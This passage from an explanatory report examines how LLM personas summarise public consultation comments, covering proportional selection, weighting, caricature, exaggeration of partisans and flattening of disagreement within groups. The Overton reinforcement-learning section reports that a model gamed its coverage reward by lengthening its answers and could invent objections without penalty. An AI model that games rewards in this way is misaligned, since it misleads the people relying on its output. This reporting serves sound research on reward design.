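The rule does not determine which reasons fill the last three places, because the remaining responses on each side are tied. A second response about air quality could take the place that might have gone to parking. If there were ten places, a group of ten people would be large enough to guarantee one, so the people who want parking would be sure to get a place. The number of places therefore determines how small a group can be and still be guaranteed a place, and Kraiczy and colleagues leave that number to the operator.

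Their guarantee for the people behind the simulations depends on how faithful the simulations are. The theory represents preferences and responses as directions, and the value of a response to a person is the cosine of the angle between the two. If everyone in a group is within an angle β of some response, the efficient version of the method guarantees the group its share of responses within

β + 2α + 4η

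of at least one member. Here α is the largest gap between any person's preferences and what that person's simulation writes. The system predicts the simulations' answers before deciding which ones to run, and η is the largest error in those predictions. With invented values of 20° for β, 15° for α and 5° for η, the sum is 70°. The guaranteed value then falls from 0.94 to 0.34. Because α is the largest gap, not the average, one very poor simulation weakens the guarantee for everybody.

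Operators can also simulate just a random sample of the population if they accept a looser guarantee. For 8 billion people, ten places, a margin of three percentage points on group size and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the paper's formula gives about 16,000 simulations, although the figure in its text is roughly 9,000.

The experiments could not measure α because the researchers did not know what the real people would have preferred, so they treated the simulated answers as the people's true preferences. One test simulated 310 participants in an online discussion of the 2024 US campus protests. The other drew on 4,567 Reddit users who judge strangers' personal disputes, with 300 of them in the evaluation. For every number of places from three to ten, the budget rule met the proportionality condition more often than random selection or a standard clustering method. Its success rate fell as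 the number of places rose, probably because smaller groups can then claim a place and prediction errors affect them more. These results show that a few simulations can represent a larger pool of simulations, but not whether the pool represents the people.

Proportional selection can leave out a minority view, so an official who reads the selected responses might not learn that anyone disagreed. In one example, simulated participants were asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, and about 80 per cent agreed. With four places to fill, a group needed 25 per cent of the pool to claim one, and the cluster that disagreed was too small. Random selection and clustering did include people who disagreed, but both failed the proportionality condition because they left too few places for the majority.

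Kraiczy and colleagues select the responses but leave the final synthesis to future work. A full SAGE system would therefore still need a moderator to turn the proportional selection into prose, and nothing guarantees that the prose would keep the proportions. Public consultations could avoid some of these difficulties by applying the budget rule to residents' own comments instead of simulated responses, but the operator would still need votes or predictions to know how much each resident values the others' comments.

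### Who sets the weights?

Boehmer and colleagues give an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Giving both opinions equal space would be false balance. They write that it can be "highly misleading", although it would meet a weaker standard that only requires both opinions to appear. In the error model, the error from equal weights is the distance between the two groups multiplied by how far the larger group's share exceeds one half. For groups one point apart, this error is 0.10 for a 60–40 split, 0.40 for 90–10 and 0.45 for 95–5.

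Strict proportionality has the opposite problem, as the pension example shows. A summary can avoid both problems by including the number of comments for each reason, so that "personal liberty (5 comments)" can take up as much room as "air quality (35 comments)" without suggesting equal support. A model that assigns comments to reasons will make some mistakes, so the operator should check a sample by hand.

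The right weights also depend on whom the summary should represent. Plurals uses a survey of the US population, and modular pluralism can use party registration. Neither reflects who responds to a particular consultation. If 60 per cent of the town-centre comments support the closure but a survey finds the town evenly divided, weights of 60 to 40 would represent the comments, and equal weights would represent the town. An operator might also give more weight to the people most affected by the decision, such as disabled residents who need to reach the shops by car.

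There is no technical way to choose among these weightings, and a small change in weights can turn a majority into a tie. The operator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the summaries and publish the weights with the result. Letting the reader change the population, as SAGE proposes, makes the choice visible, but it would also let a councillor try several populations until one supports the plan.

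Even good weights don't help people whose views fit no persona, because those views receive a weight of zero. In modular pluralism, the remedy is to add another community model. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures, the distance between the system's answers and survey responses from Asian countries fell by 5 per cent. With a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the distance for African countries fell by 7 per cent. But someone has to notice the gap first, and then find enough text to train on. In a consultation, the operator can find such gaps by comparing each comment with the merged summary and listing those it doesn't reflect. The ten comments about parking would be on that list, whichever standpoints the operator had chosen.

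### Training one model to give several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single small model, without separate personas, to answer with several perspectives and a short summary of them. "Overton" in the title refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable at a given time.

During training, the model writes several responses to a description of a situation, and a scoring program compares each one with a list of reference perspectives. The reward has two main parts:

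- Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match a perspective in the response. Each can match only once, so repeating a popular view earns nothing extra.
- Uniqueness is the share of the model's perspectives that remain after the program groups near-duplicates together.

Coverage counts five times as much as uniqueness, and correct formatting earns a smaller reward. Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept growing longer during training because the model raised its coverage score by writing more.

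The main test measures how strongly a response supports the reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored 47 after this training, while the untrained model scored 27 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. Modular pluralism with a larger main model scored 39, as did GPT-5.4 when explicitly asked. On OP-Bench, which tests how well responses represent different viewpoints, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, slightly higher than the trained model at 0.428, and modular pluralism scored 0.389. The trained model's advantage on the main test may therefore come partly from training on the same kind of reference perspectives.

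A single call uses less compute than a panel, and there is no separate moderator who could drop or add material when turning the perspectives into the final text. However, the model still condenses its own list into a summary, and any bias it has can affect every perspective on the list. The operator also has no separate outputs to weight or inspect.

The rewards are a poor fit for public input in two other ways. Neither main reward penalises a perspective that matches nothing on the reference list, as long as it differs from the others, so the model can invent objections without losing reward. The rewards also don't account for how many people hold each view. The reference perspectives are machine-generated and reviewed by humans, and Fu and colleagues warn that they may favour the values of majority groups. To adapt the method to consultations, a developer would have to take the reference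 perspectives from real comments and penalise points that no contributor made.

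## How simulated partisans exaggerate the groups they stand for

Left-wing and right-wing personas can each misrepresent the people they stand for, and merging their texts removes those distortions only if they happen to cancel out. The distortion researchers have studied most is caricature, in which a simulated group member's views or style exaggerate the group's distinctive traits. In the town-centre consultation, a caricatured conservative might turn every objection, including the traders' worries about lost sales, into a point about freedom.

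### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a way to measure caricature in free text. The title stands for context, model, persona and topic, which together define a simulation. The paper calls a text a caricature if it differs recognisably from what the model writes for an unspecified person and dwells on the persona's distinguishing traits at the expense of the topic. A recognisable difference alone isn't enough, because real groups do disagree about some topics.

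The method has four steps:

1. The model writes 100 texts with both a persona and a topic, 100 on the same topic as simply "a person", and 100 as the persona with no topic.
2. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. Its accuracy on texts held back from training is the individuation score, where 0.5 is chance.
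3. Software finds the words that are significantly more common in the persona's texts without a topic than in the unspecified person's texts on the topic, and the reverse. For a conservative writing about personal care and style, the persona words included "government", "values" and "traditional", and the topic words included "products" and "skincare".
4. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives a direction that runs from topic to persona. The exaggeration score measures how far the persona's texts on the topic lie in that direction.

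If c is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and this direction, then

exaggeration = (c(persona and topic) − c(topic only)) ÷ (c(persona only) − c(topic only))

A score of 0 means the persona's texts keep to the topic as closely as an unspecified person's do, while a score of 1 means they resemble those the persona writes without a topic. For example, if the similarities were 0.1 for the persona on the topic, −0.1 for the topic alone and 0.3 for the persona alone, the score would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5.

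Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 15 personas in a simulated online forum and in simulated interviews. The classifier beat chance for every persona, and in the interviews its accuracy was always above 0.95. In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. The list was similar for the interviews, with an 80-year-old persona in place of the Black persona. When the topic was how to read guitar music, the nonbinary persona wrote mainly about gender, authenticity and inclusion.

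The most caricatured topics were general, uncontroversial ones, including health, education, and philosophy and religion. Cheng and colleagues then tried topics at five levels of detail, from "health" to a question about the best thing a person had done for their mental health during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the topic became more specific. This is encouraging for consultations, because a plan to close particular streets is a specific topic and the comments give the model plenty to write about. Asking a model for "the conservative view of transport" would be riskier.

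In a test with party labels, GPT-4 completed posts by Republican and Democratic Twitter users about 16 public figures and 14 groups, such as labour unions and feminists. The individuation score was 0.88 for Republicans and 0.94 for Democrats, so the Democrats were slightly easier to recognise. The Republicans had the higher average exaggeration score, though the Democratic personas' scores were relatively high on topics about race.

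These scores compare one set of machine-written texts with another, so they cannot show whether real Republicans write that way. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. GPT-4's "woman" persona scored low, but the forum posts it wrote without an assigned topic included praise for a new vacuum cleaner.

### Comparisons with real partisans

To find out whether models exaggerate the parties' actual views, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES). In this survey, people place themselves on a scale for issues such as health insurance, usually from 1 to 7, and also say where they think each party stands. The researchers asked six models to place the parties and compared the results with party members' own positions. They described the exaggeration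 with a number γ:

estimate for a party = its members' average + γ × (its members' average − the other party's average)

If γ is zero, the estimate is accurate. Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats average 3. With GPT-4's average γ of 0.89, the estimate for Republicans would be 6.8, while with the human respondents' γ of 0.44 it would be 5.9. The six models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, with large differences between issues. A party's programme can be more extreme than its voters, which might account for some of the gap, but the humans answered the same question and exaggerated less.

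Jeoung and colleagues explain the pattern with the representativeness heuristic, a habit of human judgement. People treat a trait as typical of a group when it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. For example, red hair seems typically Irish because about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have it, compared with under 2 per cent worldwide. Warning the models about this error or asking them for reasons lowered a related stereotyping score for most models on the ANES questions, but the warning raised it for Llama 3 8B.

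Placing a party on a scale is a different task from writing as one of its members. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models write replies as 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US election, then compared them with the users' own replies to the same posts. The models received either the user's political leaning alone or the user's profile and 30 past posts.

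When given only a user's political leaning, most models simulated Republicans who were less consistently partisan than the real ones. Adding the user's past posts made the simulations more partisan, and several models became more partisan than the real users. The share of DeepSeek's replies that matched a Republican user's side rose from about 45 to 95 per cent. For users who mostly took no side, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 per cent. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' politics when it had their posts.

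The models also exaggerated style. About 13 per cent of the humans' posts had an emoji and 4 per cent a hashtag, but such markers appeared in over 49 per cent of Mistral's replies. Some campaign hashtags, including #MAGA, were 10 to 15 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones. The models caricatured both sides, but Nudo and colleagues found that they consistently tended to exaggerate right-leaning users more.

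A merge can easily remove hashtags from a consultation summary. Turning neutral people into partisans is more serious, because it could make the ten residents who want parking look like firm supporters or opponents of the closure.

### Removing parts of a persona

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested which sentences in a persona cause the exaggeration. They built personas from people who had answered the 2020 ANES survey. Each persona listed the respondent's demographics, ideology, interests and most important political issues, along with three kinds of partisan statement:

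- Feelings, such as "You love Democrats" or "You hate Donald Trump". The researchers added these when a respondent had rated a person or group at least 90 or at most 10 out of 100.
- Party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat".
- Past vote, such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020".

They removed the three kinds cumulatively. Before any interaction, the resulting agents answered a questionnaire about how warmly they felt towards each party, which traits they associated with its members and whether they would follow an opponent on social media. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers report consistent results for three other models.

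| Statements removed | Gap in warmth between the parties | Traits | Following opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points wider than in the survey | Nearly all good traits go to the agent's own side | Very rare |
| Feelings | Matches the survey | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Feelings and party identity | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | More common |
| All three | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | 46.0% of Democrats, 22.4% of Republicans |

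With the full personas, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous, but ANES has no matching question about traits, so the size of this error is unknown.

Michailidis and colleagues compared the share of agents who said they would follow opponents with Twitter figures from 2012, when 33 per cent of liberals and 20 per cent of conservatives followed people on the other side. Among agents without partisan statements, the share was 13 percentage points higher for Democrats and about two points higher for Republicans. The comparison is loose because the Twitter data cover people who followed politicians and were probably more partisan than most. The Twitter figures also describe what people did, while the agents only stated an intention.

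The size of the exaggeration therefore depends heavily on how the operator writes the persona. With the same model and the same respondents, changing a few sentences made the gap in warmth too wide, about right or too narrow. An operator could adjust the wording until the personas match a survey, but a match on one question doesn't guarantee a match on others. For example, removing the statements about feelings corrected the gap in warmth, but the agents still gave almost every good trait to their own side.

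The researchers suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records a person's position on every question, including those the person rarely thinks about. In a prompt, each answer becomes a standing instruction, with no indication of how much it matters to that person. Adding unrelated detail did not reduce political polarisation, which stayed the same when half the agents had "You love soccer" in their personas and half had "You hate soccer".

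The agents also used a simulated social network, where each had a private persona and a short public biography. Removing partisan statements from the biographies alone had little effect on who followed whom. When the statements were also removed from the private personas, the parties went from almost complete separation to having a substantial number of ties between them. If the same holds for a debate between summarising personas, hiding party labels from the other participants will reduce exaggeration less than rewriting the personas.

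For a consultation, the operator can usually leave feelings about parties out of a persona's description. A persona that opposes the town-centre closure needs a position on the closure and reasons for that position. A sentence about hating the governing party could lead it to attribute bad motives to the closure's supporters.

### Members' views and outsiders' guesses

A persona may also mislead because the model writes what outsiders believe about a group. For instance, a model could describe a conservative as progressives imagine one. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested for this with three surveys in which partisans' views of their own side differ from how the other side sees them:

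- Pew Research Center asked Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between the ratings a party receives from its own members and from its opponents.
- Braley and colleagues asked whether each party's members would undermine democracy to help their side. The gap is the difference between what opponents expect of a party and what its own members expect.
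- Moore-Berg and colleagues asked people how the other side rates the two parties. The gap is the difference between those guesses and the ratings the other side actually gave.

A model that knows only the common image of each party should have trouble reproducing all three gaps.

Kang and colleagues compared short demographic descriptions, which included party affiliation, with long life stories. A model wrote each story by answering a series of open-ended interview questions as one person, with its earlier answers in its context. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray material such as computer code. The researchers generated about 40,000 stories, averaging around 2,500 tokens, and matched them to the human respondents by demographics and party.

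They used base models, which have not been trained further to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o with a method in which simulated experts, such as a political scientist, first analyse the life story. The table shows the hostility gap for each party, with ranges across five base models.

| Respondents | Gap for Democrats | Gap for Republicans |
|---|---|---|
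| Humans | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Base models with short descriptions | 0.05–0.69 | 0.09–0.63 |
| Base models with long life stories | 0.70–1.26 | 0.94–1.32 |
| GPT-4o with expert analysis | 1.26 | 1.49 |

On this measure, the base models understated partisanship. When given short descriptions, they reproduced less than half of the gap between human partisans. Life stories brought them closer, but they still fell short. GPT-4o came near the human averages, but its answers varied only about half as much as people's, so it made the two parties look more distinct than they are.

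The other surveys gave less uniform results. GPT-4o slightly overstated how much more likely a party's opponents are to expect it to undermine democracy, with gaps of 0.46 and 0.50, compared with 0.45 and 0.40 in humans. When guessing the other side's ratings, Llama 3.1 70B with short descriptions got the direction wrong. Qwen2 72B, given its description as questions and answers, produced a gap of 4.4 for Republicans, compared with 1.2 in humans. Using a life story reduced the gap to 2.7, still more than twice the human figure.

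Kang and colleagues also varied the stories, using Mistral Small and the survey about the other side's ratings. Lengthening the stories from about 600 to 2,100 words brought the spread of answers closer to that of humans. Checking the stories for consistency reduced the distance between the simulated and human answers by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans.

These results don't contradict the soccer test, because one added hobby is very different from a long and coherent biography. But they may not carry over to summarising. An operator would normally use a model trained to follow instructions, and Kang and colleagues got their life-story results from models without that training.

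### Errors by party, group and model

A caricature could also affect whom a simulated partisan befriends. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) created 100 personas from respondents to another ANES survey and asked five models which of the other personas each one would befriend. The survey had asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats or Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), and the researchers converted each persona's choices to the same scale.

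Both Llama 3.1 models and Qwen 2.5 72B separated the parties too sharply, giving personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama 3.1 70B's errors exceeded one point on the scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B instead generally gave personas too few Republican friends, even when the persona was a Republican.

The errors also varied by social group. All five models gave Hispanic personas and those with at least a bachelor's degree too few Democratic friends, and gave atheist personas too many. Protestant personas and those aged 75 or over had too few Republican friends. An operator who checks only the average Republican and the average Democrat would miss these errors.

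Such differences can exist even when the overall score is good. Tonin and colleagues compared pairs of networks that came from the same model and had almost the same overall tendency for people to befriend those who had voted as they did. For some combinations of parties, the same persona's mix of friends still differed by about one point between the two networks.

Part of the mismatch with the survey may come from the task. People don't choose their families and often meet friends through work or neighbours, whereas the personas could pick anyone from a list. This could explain why some models separated the parties too much. It doesn't easily explain why two models gave Republican personas too few Republican friends, or why the models' results differed on the same task.

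A correction designed for one model may make another worse. If an operator finds that Llama 3.1 70B's partisan personas need toning down, writes an instruction to do that, and then switches to Qwen 2.5 7B, the same instruction could weaken a Republican persona that was already too weak.

### Why exaggerations on opposite sides may not cancel

The evidence gives little reason to expect the personas' distortions to cancel when their outputs are merged. GPT-4 exaggerated Republicans more than Democrats on average, and the models that simulated X users caricatured the right more than the left. Sometimes both personas err in the same direction, so combining them preserves the error. Mistral 7B, for example, gave both Republicans and Democrats too few Republican friends.

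Even if the distortions in position cancelled out, the summary could still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a progressive persona writes for supporters of the town-centre closure and a conservative persona writes for opponents. The operator gives them 60 and 40 per cent of the summary, to match the comments. The last column is invented.

| Reason | Share of comments | Share of the merged summary |
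|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 35% | 50% |
| Safety | 15% | 10% |
| Only with more parking | 10% | 0% |
| Loss of trade | 25% | 15% |
| Disabled access | 10% | 0% |
| Personal liberty | 5% | 25% |

Supporters and opponents are balanced exactly, so the distance over the two sides is zero. Over the six reasons, the distance is 0.35, and only four of them are covered. Liberty grows to five times its share because it sounds distinctively conservative. Disabled access disappears because people on the left and the right both care about it, so it does little to distinguish them. A councillor would conclude that most opponents object on principle and might not think of offering parking permits to disabled residents.

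Jeoung and colleagues found that, on a questionnaire about moral values, most models overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority but came close to Republicans' own answers on avoiding harm and on purity. Making a persona more moderate overall would not correct this uneven exaggeration, because it would weaken the accurate values along with the exaggerated ones.

Personas can also understate partisan hostility. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones, but Kang and colleagues' base models with short descriptions showed much less hostility than real partisans. So did most of the simulated Republicans on X whose prompts gave only a political leaning. A persona that understates hostility would turn a resident's firm objection into a mild reservation.

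## How simulated groups lose their internal disagreement

A persona can match its group's average view and still misrepresent the group by omitting the disagreement among its members, an error called flattening. Flattening differs from caricature, but the two often occur together, and they can cancel out in a check that measures only the overall spread of opinions.

### Variance within groups and between them

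Variance is the average squared distance of opinions from their mean. In a population made up of groups, it has two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

Variance within groups measures how much members differ from their own group's mean, and variance between groups measures how far apart the group means are. Caricature pushes the means apart, which raises the variance between groups. Flattening lowers the variance within groups.

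Take two groups of equal size, with opinions on a line from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

| | Group means | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Simulation | −0.6 and +0.6 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The totals are identical, but the simulation has lost more than two thirds of the variance within groups. If opinions in each group follow a bell curve, about 11 per cent of the real left-wing group are to the right of centre, compared with only 0.4 per cent of the simulated one.

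### Sixteen identities and 3,200 participants

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, give two reasons why a model might write poorly as a member of a group. First, people seldom state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group often comes from someone outside it. A model told to write as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people write about blindness. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. Second, training rewards a model for assigning high probability to likely text, which they expect to favour common answers over the variety within a group.

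The researchers compared 2023 versions of Llama 2 Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with responses from 3,200 people in the United States. The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability, but not political party. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from every model, 100 from members of the group and 100 from outsiders imitating a member.

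Six measures then compared the models' answers with those of members and imitators. The table counts how often, across all four models, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' answers than to the members'. The total for political questions is larger because each identity had two of them.

| Identity | "What is it like to be …?" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
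| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models also misportrayed members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Wang and colleagues suspect that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders write about more than members do. Those groups may include political parties.

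When simulating a group, the models also gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and on nearly every measure. 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually fell into only three of five possible categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they".

The size of this effect is uncertain. People sorted their own answers into the five categories, while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers, which could account for part of the difference. Two of the other measures use embeddings, which can fail to distinguish repeated ideas from a shared style, according to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The paper reports that answers to the same prompt have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, so an average of 0.8 is weak evidence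 that the ideas are the same.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Replacing a label such as "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. It helped less for white men and women. A party label has no obvious equivalent, because a name reveals little about how someone votes.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not restore human variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 was writing nonsense, and its answers matched people's only in the number of unusual word sequences.
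- Personas with no demographic labels, such as short lists of hobbies and tastes, produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic ones. The researchers did not compare these answers with people's, so some of the extra range may consist of views that nobody holds.

### What newer models show

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave 11 models descriptions of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and compared the spread of the models' answers within each country with that of the real answers. The standard deviation was 0.87 of the human value for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.60 for Claude Opus 4. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so Claude Opus 4 kept only 36 per cent of the human variance. Of these three models, Gemini kept the most spread but matched individual respondents least often.

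These results complicate the explanation based on the training objective. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained only to predict text, had a ratio of 1.22, so its answers were more varied than people's. After further training on examples of good responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. In principle, a model predicts text best by matching how often each answer occurs, not by always choosing the most common one. Much of the loss of variety may therefore come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

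Ziaei's main test always took the model's most probable answer, which can itself reduce variety. If 60 per cent of people who fit a description agree and 40 per cent disagree, a model that estimates these shares correctly will still answer "agree" every time. Ziaei also tested higher temperatures on two models with extra training on survey data, and the ratios rose only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.62 to 0.65. The other models might have responded differently.

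Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a simulation preserves disagreement. In Ziaei's data, always giving each country's most common answer would be right 63 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models, but would show no disagreement within any country. An operator who chooses persona prompts by how often they reproduce individual answers may therefore end up with the prompts that produce the least varied answers.

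Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other larger models did no better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A high share can result from a wider gap between groups (caricature), less variety within them (flattening), or both, and this measure cannot separate the two.

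### A public of consistent partisans

Bang, Kim and Min measured both errors in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three US surveys. The table shows results for a survey with 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the simulated value divided by the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

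| Measure | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The simulated parties were too far apart and too uniform. Within parties, the opinions Gemma generated had 56 per cent of the real standard deviation, the same proportion as in the worked example above. Opinions on different issues were also too strongly correlated, so a persona's view on climate predicted its view on veterans' care much better than a real person's would.

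Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most people form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly those who follow politics closely have consistent ideologies. The personas answered as if everyone followed politics closely. GPT-6.1 Sol showed this pattern most strongly, although it answered all the questions in one call, which may have encouraged consistency. In a consultation on a single plan, the equivalent error would be a simulated supporter who accepts every argument for the closure and none against it.

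### Why noisier answers do not restore disagreement

Variety within a group can come from lasting differences between people or from randomness in each person's answers. Only the lasting differences are disagreement. Test-retest reliability separates the two by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating their answers. For simulated people, it is

reliability = variance between people's average answers ÷ (variance between people's average answers + average variance of one person's answers)

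In the worked example, suppose the simulation's within-group variance of 0.05 comes entirely from lasting differences between personas. An operator then raises the temperature until the within-group variance reaches the real value of 0.16. The added 0.11 is random, so reliability within each group is 0.05 ÷ 0.16, or 0.31. The spread now matches the real one, but a persona that opposes the town-centre closure in one run may support it in the next.

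Bang and colleagues found this problem with Qwen. Higher temperatures, life stories and instructions to avoid party stereotypes mostly weakened the excessive correlations between issues, but reliability fell to 33–59 per cent of the human level. When people retook the survey ten days later, 8 per cent of their answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with 15–18 per cent between two independent answers from the personas. When the researchers made the personas answer more consistently, the correlations rose again, to 1.6–1.9 times the human level.

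Randomness was less of a problem in the other two models. Most of Gemma's personas were about as reliable as people, and GPT-6.1 Sol's were at least as reliable, but they were consistently too partisan.

Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views reduced the correlation between issues by at most about 15 per cent. Unexpectedly, it also made members of the same party even more alike in every model and survey. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the standard deviation within parties fell from 0.41 to 0.33 of the human value. The gap between the parties also narrowed, so the personas may all have moved to similar moderate positions.

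### Giving each persona stable differences

Bang and colleagues' own method builds disagreement into the personas before they answer. Each persona receives a randomly drawn level of political engagement, a set of priorities among six values, and positions on particular issues that differ from its party's. These differences are larger and more frequent for personas who rarely follow politics. For example, one strong Democrat in the study is noticeably more conservative on taxes and more liberal on bank regulation than most people who share his politics.

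The researchers then increase the probability of each persona's most likely answers, so that the persona responds consistently, and adjust the overall results to match published figures for each party. With Qwen, this brought reliability to 95 per cent of the human level and the correlation between issues to 1.10 times the human value.

They also measured the error across the whole pattern of correlations. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10 on this measure. At 90 per cent of human reliability, the method scored 1.65 with Qwen, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. It had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, though its lead was uncertain in one. Replacing the added traits with unrelated details, such as hobbies, gave an error of 2.10, so longer descriptions alone do not explain the improvement.

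The method has limits for public input. A persona's stated differences did not carry over to issues its description left out. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the method beat the alternatives when the researchers adjusted only the overall totals, but not when they also adjusted the results for each party. Most importantly, the differences are random. They make a simulated public statistically resemble a real one, but they don't supply the reasons residents gave, which a summary needs.

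### What one persona per side leaves out

A panel with one persona per side has no variance between personas on the same side. In the town-centre consultation, suppose the 50 firm supporters are at +1 and the ten who want more parking are at 0. The average for all 60 is +0.83. A persona at that point would write as a slightly hesitant supporter, though none of the 60 people is one.

The people most at risk are those who differ from the typical member of their side:

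- Dissenters disagree with most of their group, like a left-wing resident who opposes the closure.
- Conditional supporters accept the plan only if it changes.
- Cross-pressured people have interests or loyalties on both sides, like a shopkeeper who fears losing trade but has a child with asthma.

The operator can write a persona for someone whose opinion clashes with their group label, but in tests of incongruous personas, models followed such descriptions less reliably.

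A neutral persona may be a poor substitute for these people. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) asked models from 2023 and 2024 to rate how harmful various claims would be to certain groups. The models gave ratings as men, as women and from a neutral or average standpoint. An average of men's and women's views must lie between the two, but Mistral Large's neutral ratings fell outside that range on all four divisive topics with each of the four prompts the researchers used.

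Survey evidence may overstate how much disagreement within a group summaries would lose. A survey persona gives one answer, but a summary can report several views, and the comments supply opinions that the model would not have produced on its own. In the PoliSum tests, GPT-4o conveyed how much each side's passages agreed at least as well as human writers did. The studies of flattening did not give the models comments to summarise, so they cannot show how much of the lost disagreement the comments would restore. An operator can at least ask each persona to report disagreements within its side, then check whether the parking condition appears.

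### Would more personas per side help?

Adding personas reduces the chance of missing a view only if some of the personas would express it. Suppose an operator draws 100 left-wing personas from the simulated group in the worked example. Their variance will be about 0.05, and it will stay there if the operator adds more. A sample of 100 real members would include about 11 people to the right of centre, but the operator would need about 270 personas to expect one on that side.

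The experiments support this reasoning. Wang and colleagues drew 100 answers per identity, and Bang and colleagues simulated hundreds of respondents with different demographic profiles, but both teams still found too little variety within groups.

Adding personas from other models doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared conversations among agents from one model family with conversations that mixed families. Late in the conversations, the mixed groups scored 0.25 for diversity of meaning, while the single-family groups scored between 0.22 and 0.41. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found that when four models were mixed, the choice of model explained 32 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 6 per cent. Comments per post don't measure opinions,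 but the result suggests that some of the variety in a mixed panel comes from differences between models, which may not match differences between residents.

More personas can help if they have different, stable positions that real contributors hold, but the panel has to be fairly large. If one contributor in ten holds a view and the operator draws faithful personas at random, the panel needs 22 personas for a 90 per cent chance of including that view. In a consultation, it is easier to look for the view in the comments and assign a persona to it.

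### The case that these problems can be solved

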